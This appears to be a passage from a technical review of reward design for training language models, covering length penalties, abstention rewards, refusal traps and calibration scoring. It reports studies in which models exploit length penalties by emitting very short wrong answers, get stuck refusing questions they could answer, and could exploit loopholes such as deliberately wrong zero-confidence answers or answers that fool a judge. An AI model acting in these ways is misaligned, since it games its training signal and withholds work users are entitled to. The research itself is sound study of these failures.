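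Yu (2026), in *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical*, tested the effect by training a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school word problems. Each response scored 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, minus a penalty that rose with its length to a maximum of 0.3. The model solved about 71.5% of the test problems before training. After 40 training steps, it solved 8% on average over four runs, and its responses had shrunk to between 3 and 18 tokens. With a maximum penalty of 0.5, the average response was a single token and accuracy was zero. Yu designed the test after an incident in which a search agent's answers shrank from about 24 characters to about 7.

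When Yu removed groups whose answers were all right or all wrong, and kept everything else the same, accuracy rose to 75.4%. Removing groups with equal total rewards did not help (4.0%), because the length penalty made the totals in failed groups unequal, so the filter kept them. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation also prevented the collapse without a filter, and accuracy was 71.8%. Most of these variations were run only once, and all used Qwen models.

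The damage also depended on how hard the problems were. On the word problems, a seven-billion-parameter model failed every attempt in at most one group in 32, so Yu expected little pressure there. On harder mathematics, the same model's accuracy fell to zero within about 30 steps. A theorem prover working at the limit of its ability would be at greater risk.

These models learned to give up by producing very short wrong answers to problems they had previously solved. They did not learn to say "I don't know". In a system that accepts refusals, a refusal would probably be the short response with the smallest length penalty. Researchers have observed the collapse in trained models, but the last step, to explicit refusal under a pass-or-fail reward with a length penalty, is an inference.

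### What training recipes do about failed groups

The most common way to handle an all-failed group is to discard it. *DAPO* (2025), an open-source training system, keeps sampling until every group in the batch contains both correct and wrong answers. Adding this step raised its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 42 to 50. Because the filter is based on correctness rather than total reward, it also removes the groups in which a length penalty would do the most harm.

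However, the learner learns nothing from a question when its group is discarded. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that, with a fixed group size, hard questions will mostly drop out and training will concentrate on moderately difficult ones. It proposes varying the number of responses so that hard questions get more chances to produce a pass. The filter can also distort measured pass rates. On questions with a 2% chance of passing, the groups of eight that survive have an average pass rate of 13%. A developer who computed J from those groups alone would get 0.87 instead of 0.98.

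Other methods create a training signal when the rewards provide none. According to the overview in *EP-GRPO* (2026), a method called RL-ZVP derives advantages from the model's uncertainty about each token. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) uses a "silence penalty", which subtracts 0.5 from every advantage in an all-wrong group to force the model to explore. This penalty should encourage attempts when the group consists of eight refusals, but when it consists of eight failed proofs, the penalty makes failed proofs less likely and everything else, including refusals, more likely.

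The safest way to handle length in failed groups is to penalize it only in correct answers. Wrong answers then score the same whatever their length, which restores the tie in those groups. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) does this to prevent training from collapsing, and *Learning When to Stop* (2025) does it to avoid discouraging the model from trying harder on difficult inputs. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a further safeguard in Short-RL, a method that turns off the length penalty if accuracy drops.

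Several recipes still penalize long wrong answers. In *ERR+* (2026), a short correct answer earns a bonus and a short wrong one doesn't, but a wrong answer longer than the group's average loses reward. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) gives a similar formula for Kimi k1.5 and warns that it could encourage models to exploit the reward by giving shorter responses. Withholding the bonus from short wrong answers doesn't solve the problem when every answer in the group is wrong. If the short answer gets 0 and the long one gets −0.2, the short one is above average and training reinforces it.

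Penalizing only very long responses is less risky. *DAPO* applies no length penalty up to 16,384 tokens, then a penalty that rises gradually to its maximum at 20,480. *Apriel-Reasoner* (Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2026) also penalizes length only near the limit. Wrong answers there receive the full penalty, while correct ones receive a smaller penalty on questions that the group mostly failed. It also discards groups with zero advantage. The trained model improved on its starting point on four benchmarks while writing 30–50% less, so a length penalty on wrong answers doesn't always lead to collapse.

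A length penalty can discourage correct answers even when it applies only to them. In *Think Twice* (2026), a correct answer earned 0.5 if it was longer than the median correct answer and 1 if it was shorter, while a wrong answer earned 0. Once more than two thirds of the answers in a group were correct, the average reward exceeded 0.5, and training began to make long correct answers less likely. Accuracy fell on two benchmarks. The remedy was to set any negative advantage for a correct answer to zero. *ExpThink* (2026) reports a harsher version in which long correct answers earned nothing and the model learned to write very short answers. Under that rule, a prover would earn no more for a long valid proof than for a refusal.

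### Refusals that hide improvement

Unlike an attempt, a refusal doesn't show whether the prover would have passed. Suppose a prover had a 1% chance of solving geometry problems early in training and learned to skip them. Training on algebra later raises that chance to 40%, but the prover's geometry log still contains only refusals, so it doesn't show which were sensible and which are outdated.

Learning theorists study this problem as apple tasting, a model introduced by Helmbold, Littlestone and Long. A learner decides whether each apple is good and finds out only if it eats the apple. It can mistakenly eat a bad apple or throw away a good one, but it never learns about the second mistake. For a prover, eating an apple is attempting a theorem, and throwing away a good one is declining a theorem it could have proved.

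Suppose there are 10,000 questions, 100 of each of 100 kinds, and at most one kind is provable. If the learner found out after every decision whether the question was provable, it could decline everything until a provable question turned up and make at most one mistake. With one-sided feedback, it has to try each kind to find out, which may take 100 failed attempts. If it never tries the provable kind, it misses all 100 provable questions. Even if it chooses at random which kinds to try, its expected number of mistakes in the worst case is at least 50.

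The 100 in this example is the square root of 10,000, and the pattern is general. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) shows that when some rule in a known set classifies every item correctly, the expected number of mistakes over T rounds either stays bounded, grows like the square root of T, or grows in proportion to T, depending on the set of rules. With full feedback, the middle case doesn't exist. One-sided feedback therefore does lead to more mistakes, but often only modestly more, provided that the learner keeps tasting.

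Letting the learner choose the order helps only sometimes. Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026) prove in *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* that this freedom adds a fourth possibility, in which mistakes grow without limit but no faster than the logarithm of the number of items. Other sets of rules still lead to roughly square-root growth. In the example above, the learner has to try each kind whatever order it chooses.

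A language model rarely refuses with complete certainty, so it will occasionally attempt a question by chance. Let a be the probability that it attempts a question and q the chance that the attempt passes. Its expected reward is then aq. If a logistic function converts an internal score v into a, the average push towards attempting is

$$\frac{d(aq)}{dv} = a(1-a)q$$

The push is positive, so J favors recovery, but the push almost vanishes when a is small. A model that attempts a question half the time gets a push about 2,500 times as strong as one that attempts it once in 10,000 times.

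In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) observed this kind of trap in Qwen models trained on short factual questions. Unlike J, their reward also penalized errors, and that penalty started the refusals. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering a set of 500 questions fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. When the researchers forced the model to answer those questions, it was right 94–97% of the time, so it had kept the ability to answer them.

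The KL penalty did not bring the model out of refusal. Che and colleagues show that its push on the decision to answer contains the same factor, a(1 − a), as the reward's, so the two fade together. Discarding all-refusal groups and sampling more does not help either. It fills the batch with useful groups, but the model has to generate many more responses, and the expected push per response stays the same. One run with a seven-billion-parameter model did recover, after about 6,000 steps of almost total refusal. The experiment is good evidence that a model can get stuck in refusal, but none of these studies has shown this happening under J alone.

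The standard remedy is forced exploration, in which the training software makes the learner attempt a small random share of the questions it would otherwise decline. If the prover skips 1,000 geometry problems and the software forces attempts at 2% of them, a true pass rate of 40% would produce about eight passes in 20 attempts. With a pass rate of 1%, there would be only an 18% chance of seeing any pass, so a small improvement takes longer to detect. The forced attempts also have to continue throughout training, because the prover's abilities change. (The apples in the mathematical model do not.)

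This exploration takes computing time but does not make J worse, provided that refusals count as failures. Otherwise, every failed forced attempt makes J worse, and the learner appears to deteriorate only because someone checked. The update after a forced pass has to make the learner more likely to begin an attempt, not just better at the steps that follow, or the learner will improve at geometry and keep skipping it.

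## Giving errors and abstentions different rewards

The obvious fix is to reward abstentions more than errors. In what most papers call a ternary reward, a correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and an error −λ. Answering then has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ), which is 50% for a penalty of λ = 1.

Suppose a model writes eight responses to one question: one is correct, four are wrong and three abstain. Group-relative training turns the rewards into these advantages:

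| Rewards (correct, wrong, abstain) | Correct response | Each wrong response | Each abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| 1, −1, 0 | +1.98 | −0.90 | +0.54 |

Only the three-outcome reward scores abstentions differently from errors. Under it, the group's mean reward is −0.375, so an abstention scores above average and training reinforces it.

The model does not need to be told its chance of success. An abstention's reward is above average whenever λ times the number of errors exceeds the number of correct answers, that is, when the success rate among attempts is below λ/(1 + λ). In this example, the success rate is one in five. If four responses had been correct and one wrong, each abstention would have received −0.54, and training would have discouraged abstaining.

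The three-outcome reward works less well in groups with no correct answer. Under a two-outcome reward, these groups provide no training signal. Under the three-outcome reward, a group with five errors and three abstentions gives each abstention an advantage of +1.29 and each error −0.77. These values are the same for every positive λ, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it out. A penalty of 0.01 should discourage only attempts with less than about a 1% chance of success. On a theorem with a 2% chance, however, most groups contain no correct answer, and each of those that includes an abstention pushes the model towards abstaining. Leaving out the division, as some versions of group-relative training do, restores the intended threshold.

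### One model, two rewards

The studies of over-answering lacked a comparison in which the same model trains on both kinds of reward. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, supply one. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions. One version of the reward gave 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, and the other gave abstentions 0. They then tested the models on CRAG and three other question sets, with and without retrieved documents to consult. These are the averages over the four sets, as rounded percentages of correct, wrong and abstaining responses:

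| | Before training | Two-outcome reward | Three-outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, with documents | 38 / 54 / 8 | 52 / 48 / 0 | 44 / 19 / 37 |
| Qwen, with documents | 39 / 47 / 15 | 48 / 50 / 2 | 38 / 15 / 48 |
| Llama, without documents | 32 / 53 / 15 | 37 / 63 / 0 | 31 / 21 / 49 |
| Qwen, without documents | 23 / 61 / 16 | 29 / 71 / 1 | 19 / 13 / 69 |

The two-outcome reward almost eliminated abstention in every case, which is the most direct evidence so far that such a reward teaches models to answer too often. The three-outcome reward cut wrong answers by more than half, but it also reduced correct answers by 6 to 10 percentage points. The two-outcome model would therefore score better on J every time. For Llama with documents, J is 0.48 after two-outcome training and 0.56 after three-outcome training, even though the second model makes less than half as many errors.

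Some of the missing correct answers were presumably lucky guesses, but the model might have learned to find others if it had kept trying. The loss of correct answers was large on MuSiQue, whose questions take several steps to answer. There, Llama with documents gave 26% correct and 74% wrong answers after two-outcome training, compared with 15% correct and 16% wrong after three-outcome training.

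A fixed reward can thus teach a model to refuse questions that it could still learn to answer. Wei and colleagues also tried a variant in which they sampled 256 responses to each question before training and marked the question as beyond the model's knowledge if none was correct. Abstaining on a marked question then earned 1 instead of 0. Adding this rule to the three-outcome reward lowered Llama's score on CRAG (correct answers minus wrong ones) from 37.2 to 32.7. The researchers attribute the drop to the fixed labels, which aren't updated as the model's knowledge changes during training.

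Wei and colleagues also tried rewards of −0.5 and 0.5 for abstaining. Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 to 0.5 increased Llama's abstention rate on CRAG from 15% to 24% to 34% and reduced its wrong answers from 27% to 19% to 16%. They prefer 0 because it gave the highest score, but that score values an abstention at 0. If an abstention is worth half a correct answer, the model trained with 0.5 scores higher than the one trained with 0, by 51.6 to 49.2. The choice of reward therefore depends on how much worse an error is than an abstention, which the experiment can't determine.

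### Turning up the penalty

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, treat λ as a dial and train a separate model at each setting. They used Qwen3.5-4B for the harder problems in the MATH benchmark and the smaller Qwen3-1.7B for MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. All figures are percentages:

| λ | Threshold | MATH: correct | MATH: wrong | MATH: abstained | MedMCQA: correct | MedMCQA: wrong | MedMCQA: abstained |
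|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 88.5 | 11.4 | 0.1 | 50.1 | 49.9 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 50 | 87.6 | 6.3 | 6.1 | 31.9 | 21.9 | 46.2 |
| 2 | 67 | 85.8 | 6.1 | 8.2 | 15.9 | 5.2 | 78.9 |
| 5 | 83 | 81.8 | 5.2 | 13.0 | 6.3 | 0.9 | 92.8 |
| 10 | 91 | 62.9 | 2.8 | 34.4 | – | – | 99.6 |

On MATH, raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 0 to 1 reduces wrong answers by 5.2 percentage points and correct answers by only 0.9. Raising it from 5 to 10 reduces wrong answers by another 2.5 points and correct answers by 19. This second increase is still worthwhile if an error is ten times as bad as a correct answer is good, since the net score rises from about 29 to 35 per 100 problems. If the two matter equally, the increase makes the net score much worse.

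The medical model is right to refuse almost everything at λ = 10. With that penalty, it should answer only when it is at least 91% sure, but even the cautious model trained at λ = 5 was right on only 87% of the questions it answered. The refusals correctly show that a weak model is of little use when errors matter this much.

Mohamadi and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. With no penalty, the model solved about 84% of the puzzles and almost never abstained. At λ = 1, it solved 77.5%, abstained on 19.5%, and got only 3% wrong. At λ = 10, it was refusing 97% of the easy puzzles about 80 steps into training. By step 300, it was refusing only about 10% of the easy puzzles but still more than 95% of the hard ones.

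So a model that has come to refuse most questions can learn to answer again, unlike most of Che and colleagues' models, whose chance of answering had fallen below 1%. A model that still attempts 3% of the time makes at least one attempt in about a fifth of its groups of eight, so it still has some attempts to learn from. On the puzzles at λ = 20, however, the model ended up abstaining on everything according to the main text, although a caption in the appendix describes one that still answered some puzzles.

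### When refusal costs the model reward

The clearest sign that a model refuses too often is that it would have received more reward, under its own reward function, by answering more often. A high refusal rate alone is not enough to show this.

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, provide some examples. They fixed the reward for an error at −1 and varied the reward r for saying "I don't know", which puts the answering threshold at (1 + r)/2. These are their results on MedMCQA for Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct and Qwen-3-4B-Instruct, again as percentages of correct, wrong and abstaining responses:

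| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

Granite shifts abruptly to abstaining. It was right about 47% of the time before training, so its average question falls just below the 50% threshold for answering when abstaining earns 0, and heavy refusal makes sense. Refusing every question when abstaining earns 0.3 is harder to justify. That earns 0.30 per question, whereas the behavior in the row above would have earned 0.15 − 0.06 + 0.3 × 0.78, or about 0.32, under the same rule. The answers Granite gave up were right 71% of the time, which is above the 65% threshold. But the test set has only about 100 questions, so this gap could easily be noise.

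The mathematics results are clearer. Before training, Granite abstained on only 0.03% of problems in Hendrycks Math (the MATH benchmark), so reinforcement learning had almost no refusals to reinforce. It raised accuracy to 66% and produced no abstentions. Jha and colleagues then tried teaching refusal before reinforcement learning, using supervised examples in which "I don't know" replaced the answer to every question the model had got wrong. After this step and reinforcement learning with a reward of 0 for abstaining, Granite refused 96.1% of the problems, solved 1.9% and got 2.0% wrong.

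Its net score was therefore roughly zero. The version that never abstained would have scored 32 per 100 problems under the same rule (66 correct minus 34 wrong), so the refusing model did far worse on the measure its training was supposed to improve. Jha and colleagues suspect that this kind of supervised stage leaves the model saying "I don't know" so often that reinforcement learning cannot correct this. A model's starting point can determine whether training reaches the policy that the reward favors.

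### Judgment or habit?

These models may have learned only to say "I don't know" when a question looks difficult, without any better sense of what they can answer. A supervised baseline in Wei and colleagues' study fits that description. After training on CRAG questions relabeled "I don't know", it refused 91% of the grade-school math problems in GSM8K, on which the original model had scored 83%. The model trained on the three-outcome reward did not carry its caution about facts over to arithmetic. It refused only 2.7% of the problems and scored 85%.

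Mohamadi and colleagues tested more directly whether refusals were random. On the 154 MATH problems that their λ = 1 model mostly refused, the λ = 0 model, which nearly always answers, was right 34% of the time, compared with 88% on the whole set. If the refusals had been random, the two figures would have matched. On MedMCQA the difference was smaller, 38% against 50%, so the medical model's refusals were less concentrated on hard questions.

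A model's stated reasons for refusing are a poor guide to whether the puzzle could be solved. In a sample of 44 refusals on the logic puzzles, 59% cited time or effort ("This is taking too long"), and the wording was similar whether or not the λ = 0 model could usually solve the puzzle. One λ = 10 response followed a successful line of reasoning and gave up just before the solution. Mohamadi and colleagues also list five puzzles that the λ = 0 model solved in at least 86% of its attempts and the λ = 10 model refused in at least 69%. They picked these as extreme cases, but refusing a puzzle that can be solved this reliably is a mistake at any of the penalties they used up to 5, and refusing one that can be solved every time is a mistake at any penalty.

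The refusals are therefore much better than chance, but they do not accurately reflect the model's limits. Part of their success could come from surface features that show a question is difficult.

### Choosing a penalty when there is a verifier

Mohamadi and colleagues suggest choosing λ by experiment, based on the rates of errors and abstentions on a development set and the consequences of each in use. That works for a chatbot whose errors reach the user. In a verified-reasoning system, the verifier stops the errors it detects, so the penalty on a rejected attempt serves a different purpose.

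If the verifier is sound, a rejected proof costs only computing time, so λ should be tiny. If it sometimes accepts wrong answers, the penalty has to stand in for the harm done by those that slip through. With a false-acceptance rate of ε, and a false acceptance h times as harmful as a correct answer is good, the answering threshold is again hε/(1 + hε). For a verifier that accepts every correct answer, the learner's expected reward crosses zero at exactly that point if

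$$\lambda = \frac{\varepsilon(1+h)}{1-\varepsilon}$$

With h = 10, the right penalty λ is about 0.22 for a verifier with a 2% false-acceptance rate, and about 5.6 for the language-model judge that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on MATH-500. Developers can calculate λ if they know the verifier's false-acceptance rate and have decided how bad a false acceptance is.

The penalty affects only whether an attempt is worth making. No value of λ discourages the learner from finding answers that fool the judge, because a wrong answer that the judge accepts still earns the full reward of 1.

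### Confidence targets

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for errors in the question. They would add a confidence target, t, and explain that a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error loses t/(1 − t) points. The person asking can then set t to match the stakes, so the same model can be used for a quiz or in a hospital.

The formula calculates the penalty from the target threshold, so a target of 75% needs a penalty of 3 (0.75 divided by 0.25). The 2025 version of the paper mistakenly gives 2 as the penalty for 75%, but a penalty of 2 sets the threshold at 67%. A model that is 70% sure would then gain an average of 0.7 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.1 points by answering, contrary to the instruction. With a penalty of 3, it would lose an average of 0.2 points.

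Announcing penalties is useful only if models act on them. Mohamadi and colleagues announced penalties of 1, 5, 25 and 100 to 11 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if its confidence is above 99%. On MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions from medical licensing exams, none of the models abstained on any question at any penalty, although they got between 6% and 36% of the questions wrong. They hardly ever abstained on GSM8K either. In one case, DeepSeek-V3's response described a problem as ambiguous, discussed the penalty of 5 and gave "I don't know" as the safest reply, but then ended with a wrong answer.

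GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, was a partial exception. GPT-4o's abstention rate there rose, but only from 5% with no stated penalty to 21% at a penalty of 100.

*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) looks into why. It tested three models from 2024 under a rule where a correct GPQA answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so the best strategy was to refuse every question. The models refused between 6% and 42% of the time. Under the same rule, they refused between 93% and 99% of the time when the task was instead to open one of four boxes, only one of which held a prize. The models calculated the expected value of the gamble in 95 of 100 sampled responses to the box task, but in four of 100 responses to the science questions. All four of those calculations were correct.

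The models could do the calculation but seldom did it while answering physics questions. Using separate prompts to answer, state a confidence and decide whether to submit the answer improved their scores. With 1 point for a correct GPQA answer and a penalty of 8 for a wrong one, the average score of six models rose from −3.47 to −1.31. That is still below the zero a model would have scored by refusing every question.

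Other evidence is more encouraging. GPT-5 mini largely stopped abstaining when Kalai and colleagues told it that only correct answers would count. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a prompt that combines an announced payoff for abstaining, a request for a stated confidence and some principles of honest communication, and found that the payoff had the strongest effect of the three. On PopQA, which tests obscure facts, GPT-5 mini answered 97% of the questions under a plain prompt, and 53% of those answers were wrong. Under the full prompt, with 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for an error and 0.4 for abstaining, it answered 56% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong.

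These results needn't contradict each other. Zong and colleagues gave points for abstaining, whereas Mohamadi and colleagues increased the penalty for errors, and models may respond more readily to points for abstaining. GPT-5 mini is also newer than most of the models that ignored the penalties, and it was asked about obscure facts, which leave more room for uncertainty than schoolroom arithmetic. It still answered too often, though. Its payoffs imply a confidence threshold of 70%, and if it had answered only above that, more than 70% of its answers should have been right, but only 64% were.

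### Training a model to read the penalty

If models don't respond enough to announced penalties, reinforcement learning could presumably teach them to. Mohamadi and colleagues tried this on MATH by drawing λ at random from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 for each training problem and stating it in the prompt. The resulting model abstained more when the stated penalty was higher, but its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across five models each trained with a single penalty.

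Such training can easily go wrong because a policy can do reasonably well while ignoring the penalty stated in the prompt. It can behave as if the penalty were always the average, here (0 + 1 + 2 + 5 + 10)/5 = 3.6. To do better, it has to learn to use the stated number. Mohamadi and colleagues trained another model with a constant penalty of 3.6, and it slightly outperformed the one trained with varying penalties.

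For now, separate models are the more reliable way to handle different stakes, and a system can combine them. Mohamadi and colleagues' cascade tries the λ = 10 model first, then those trained with λ = 5, 2, 1 and 0, until one answers. On MATH, this solved 90.0% of the problems with an average of 1.58 queries, but it got 10.0% wrong because the last model answers nearly everything. Stopping before the last model gave 88.5% correct answers, 6.9% wrong answers and 4.6% abstentions. Per 100 problems, that is about one more correct answer and just over 0.5 more errors than the λ = 1 model gives alone.

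Asking the same model again until it answers has a similar effect, because it effectively lowers the model's threshold for answering. When the software repeated each refused puzzle up to 64 times, the λ = 1 puzzle model went from 77.5% correct to 92.5%. Its abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%, so its errors must have risen from 3% to 7%.

### Adjusting the reward to the group

Another approach leaves the stated penalty alone and adapts the training signal to each question. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, start from the rewards 1, 0 and −1 and use the other responses in the group to judge how hard the question is. If $\hat{p}$ is the share of attempts that were correct, they add

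$$1 - 2\hat{p}$$

to the advantage of every abstention. In the group of eight from the start of this section, one attempt in five was correct, so each abstention gains 0.6 and its advantage rises from 0.54 to 1.14. On a question where every attempt succeeds, each abstention loses 1.

The adjustment comes after the division by the standard deviation because giving each abstention a reward of 0.6 from the outset would have raised the group's mean and lowered the advantage of the one correct answer from 1.98 to 1.34. Training would then have reinforced correct answers to hard questions less strongly. When Pan and colleagues tried this simpler version, average accuracy fell by about 0.8 percentage points.

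A fixed reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer already treats easy and hard questions differently. An abstention has a positive advantage when wrong answers outnumber correct ones and a negative advantage when correct answers outnumber wrong ones. Pan and colleagues present the method as a cure for a fixed reward that treats all questions as equally difficult, but the adjustment always has the same sign as the existing advantage. It therefore only increases the size of that advantage, and the threshold for answering stays at 50%.

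The adjustment also worsens the problem of questions that the model could still learn, because it is largest when every attempt fails. With five errors and three abstentions, it raises each abstention's advantage from 1.29 to 2.29. The question might be impossible, or the model might have solved it after another week of training, but the adjustment is the same in both cases.

The results show little benefit from the adjustment. Pan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on 656 CRAG questions and tested them on AbstentionBench. They scored abstention by combining the share of unanswerable questions the model declined with the share of its refusals that were justified. The adjusted Llama model scored higher than the one with fixed rewards on 17 of 31 datasets, but chance alone would produce a result at least that good about a third of the time. Average accuracy was practically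 unchanged, at 72.6% against 72.7%. Each result comes from a single training run, and a version with the adjustment scaled down to 0.3 did much worse than versions at 0, 0.5 and 1, which suggests that the runs vary a lot by chance.

### Stopping partway through

All these rewards treat answering as one decision, but a system writing a long proof could give up at any of thousands of points. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) have the system decide at every token whether to continue. A correct final answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0, and stopping earns a fixed amount r between 0 and 1. The value of a partial solution is the probability that it will end in a correct answer, given everything written so far. The system stops when that value falls below r.

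Suppose stopping earns a reward r of 0.3. A solution may begin with a value of 0.6 and drop to 0.1 after a bad algebraic step. Continuing would then earn 0.1 on average, so stopping is better. J corresponds to an r of zero, so the system never has a reason to stop.

Davidov and colleagues prove that, if the system knows the true value, this rule always does at least as well as never stopping, and at least as well as deciding once before the solution begins. It isn't always the best rule, because a solution can recover. Suppose the value has fallen to 0.2, and one more line will show whether the model has caught its mistake. Half the time the value will rise to 0.4, and half the time it will fall to 0. Stopping now earns 0.3. Waiting for that line and stopping only if the value falls to 0 earns (0.4 + 0.3)/2, or 0.35 on average. The rule would still stop now, because it compares stopping now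 only with continuing to the end, not with waiting and possibly stopping later.

In practice the system has to estimate the value. Davidov and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict it from the language model's internal activity, using completed solutions labeled right or wrong. They didn't retrain the language model, so it can't learn to refuse habitually, and a developer can change r at any time.

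Their hardest test ran Phi-3-mini on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems of which the model solves 16%. When the system stopped without answering on 90% of the problems, 64% of its answers to the rest were correct, compared with 34% for the best method that decided at a fixed point. But it kept only about 6 correct answers per 100 problems, out of the 16 that the model could have produced.

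When the developer chooses what share of problems to abandon, the network only has to rank half-written solutions correctly. If the developer instead sets r directly, as the value of handing the problem to someone else, the network's estimates also have to be calibrated, so that about three in ten solutions with an estimate of 0.3 succeed. Davidov and colleagues found room for improvement in this calibration.

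## Rewarding accurate statements of confidence

A three-outcome reward builds one answering threshold into the model. Training can avoid this by leaving out abstention. The model attempts every question and states how likely its answer is to be right, and separate software later withholds answers whose stated confidence is too low. A brainstorming tool might show an answer with a stated confidence of 30%, while a hospital system would hide it. Nobody has to decide whether an abstention counts as a failure, but the reward has to encourage the model to state honest probabilities.

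### The Brier score

Let c be the stated confidence and z the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The Brier score is the squared gap between them, (c − z)², so lower is better. If the answer has a true chance p of being right, the expected score is

$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}[(c-z)^2] &= p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 \\ &= (c-p)^2 + p(1-p)\end{aligned}$$

The model can't change p(1 − p) by stating a different confidence, and the other term is zero only when c equals p. The model therefore does best by stating the true probability, which makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule. The unsquared gap between c and z looks just as reasonable but lacks this property, as an answer with p = 0.3 shows:

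| Stated confidence | Expected squared gap | Expected unsquared gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Under the unsquared gap, the model should state 0, as if it were certain to be wrong.

Under the Brier score, a model whose answer has a 0.3 chance of being correct scores best on average by stating 0.3, whether the answer is for a quiz or a hospital. A developer can therefore train one model and let each user set their own confidence threshold for accepting answers, without choosing a penalty for errors in advance.

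### Keeping the incentive to be right

Used alone, the Brier score has a loophole. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 gets a perfect score, while an honest attempt at the 30% question loses 0.21 on average. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close the loophole by adding the usual reward for a correct answer:

$$R = z - (c-z)^2$$

A right answer stated with 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one loses 0.81. If the model's answer has probability p of being right and it states p as its confidence, its average reward is p − p(1 − p), or p². This rises with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability. Attempting the 30% question with a stated confidence of 30% earns 0.09 on average, and giving up earns 0.

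The guarantee depends on the balance between the two terms. If the Brier term counts double, the average reward becomes p(2p − 1), which is negative below p = 0.5, so the model should give up on any question it would probably get wrong. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, tested this with a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions about a set of documents, two of which they had removed at random. These are the percentages of correct answers:

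| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
| Correctness and Brier | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |
| Correctness and double Brier | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |
| Brier only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Doubling the Brier term did the most damage on hard questions, as the formula predicts. By the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The same reward did almost no harm on one set of mathematics problems but drove accuracy to zero on another, so the formula shows which behavior the reward encourages but not how much a model's behavior will change. Damani and colleagues also warn against replacing the Brier term with the logarithmic score. It is also a proper scoring rule, but its penalty has no upper limit, so a deliberately wrong answer can again be the better choice.

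Damani and colleagues trained one copy of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs, and another on mathematics. They measured calibration error, where zero is perfect, by grouping answers with similar stated confidence and averaging the gap between that confidence and the share of right answers.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on other tasks | Calibration error on other tasks |
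|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: before | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA: correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA: with Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics: before | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Mathematics: correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Mathematics: with Brier term | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

Adding the Brier term lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point on the kind of question used in training. Correctness-only training worsened the models' calibration on other tasks, which fits the evidence that two-outcome rewards encourage overconfident answering. Prompting doesn't explain the improvement in calibration, because when the researchers told the correctness-only HotpotQA model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

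*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) found similar benefits with two other models. In the larger, 30-billion-parameter model, the Brier term cut the calibration error on mathematics from 0.16 to 0.03, while accuracy fell from 83.3% to 82.6%. But the same model scored 42.8% on GPQA's science questions, compared with 59.9% after correctness-only training. The guarantee describes the best policy under the reward, and it doesn't prevent training from damaging a model's performance on other subjects.

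### Averaging over every threshold

Kalai and colleagues proposed stating a confidence threshold t in the question and basing the penalty for errors on it. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Wu, Liu and colleagues first trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model this way, drawing a random threshold for each problem. The model's refusal rate barely changed with the threshold, and it refused too often even when the threshold was zero.

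The model then stated a confidence c, and the software answered if c was at least t and abstained otherwise. For each threshold t, a right answer earned 1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention 2t − 1, so answering had a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the probability of being right was above t.

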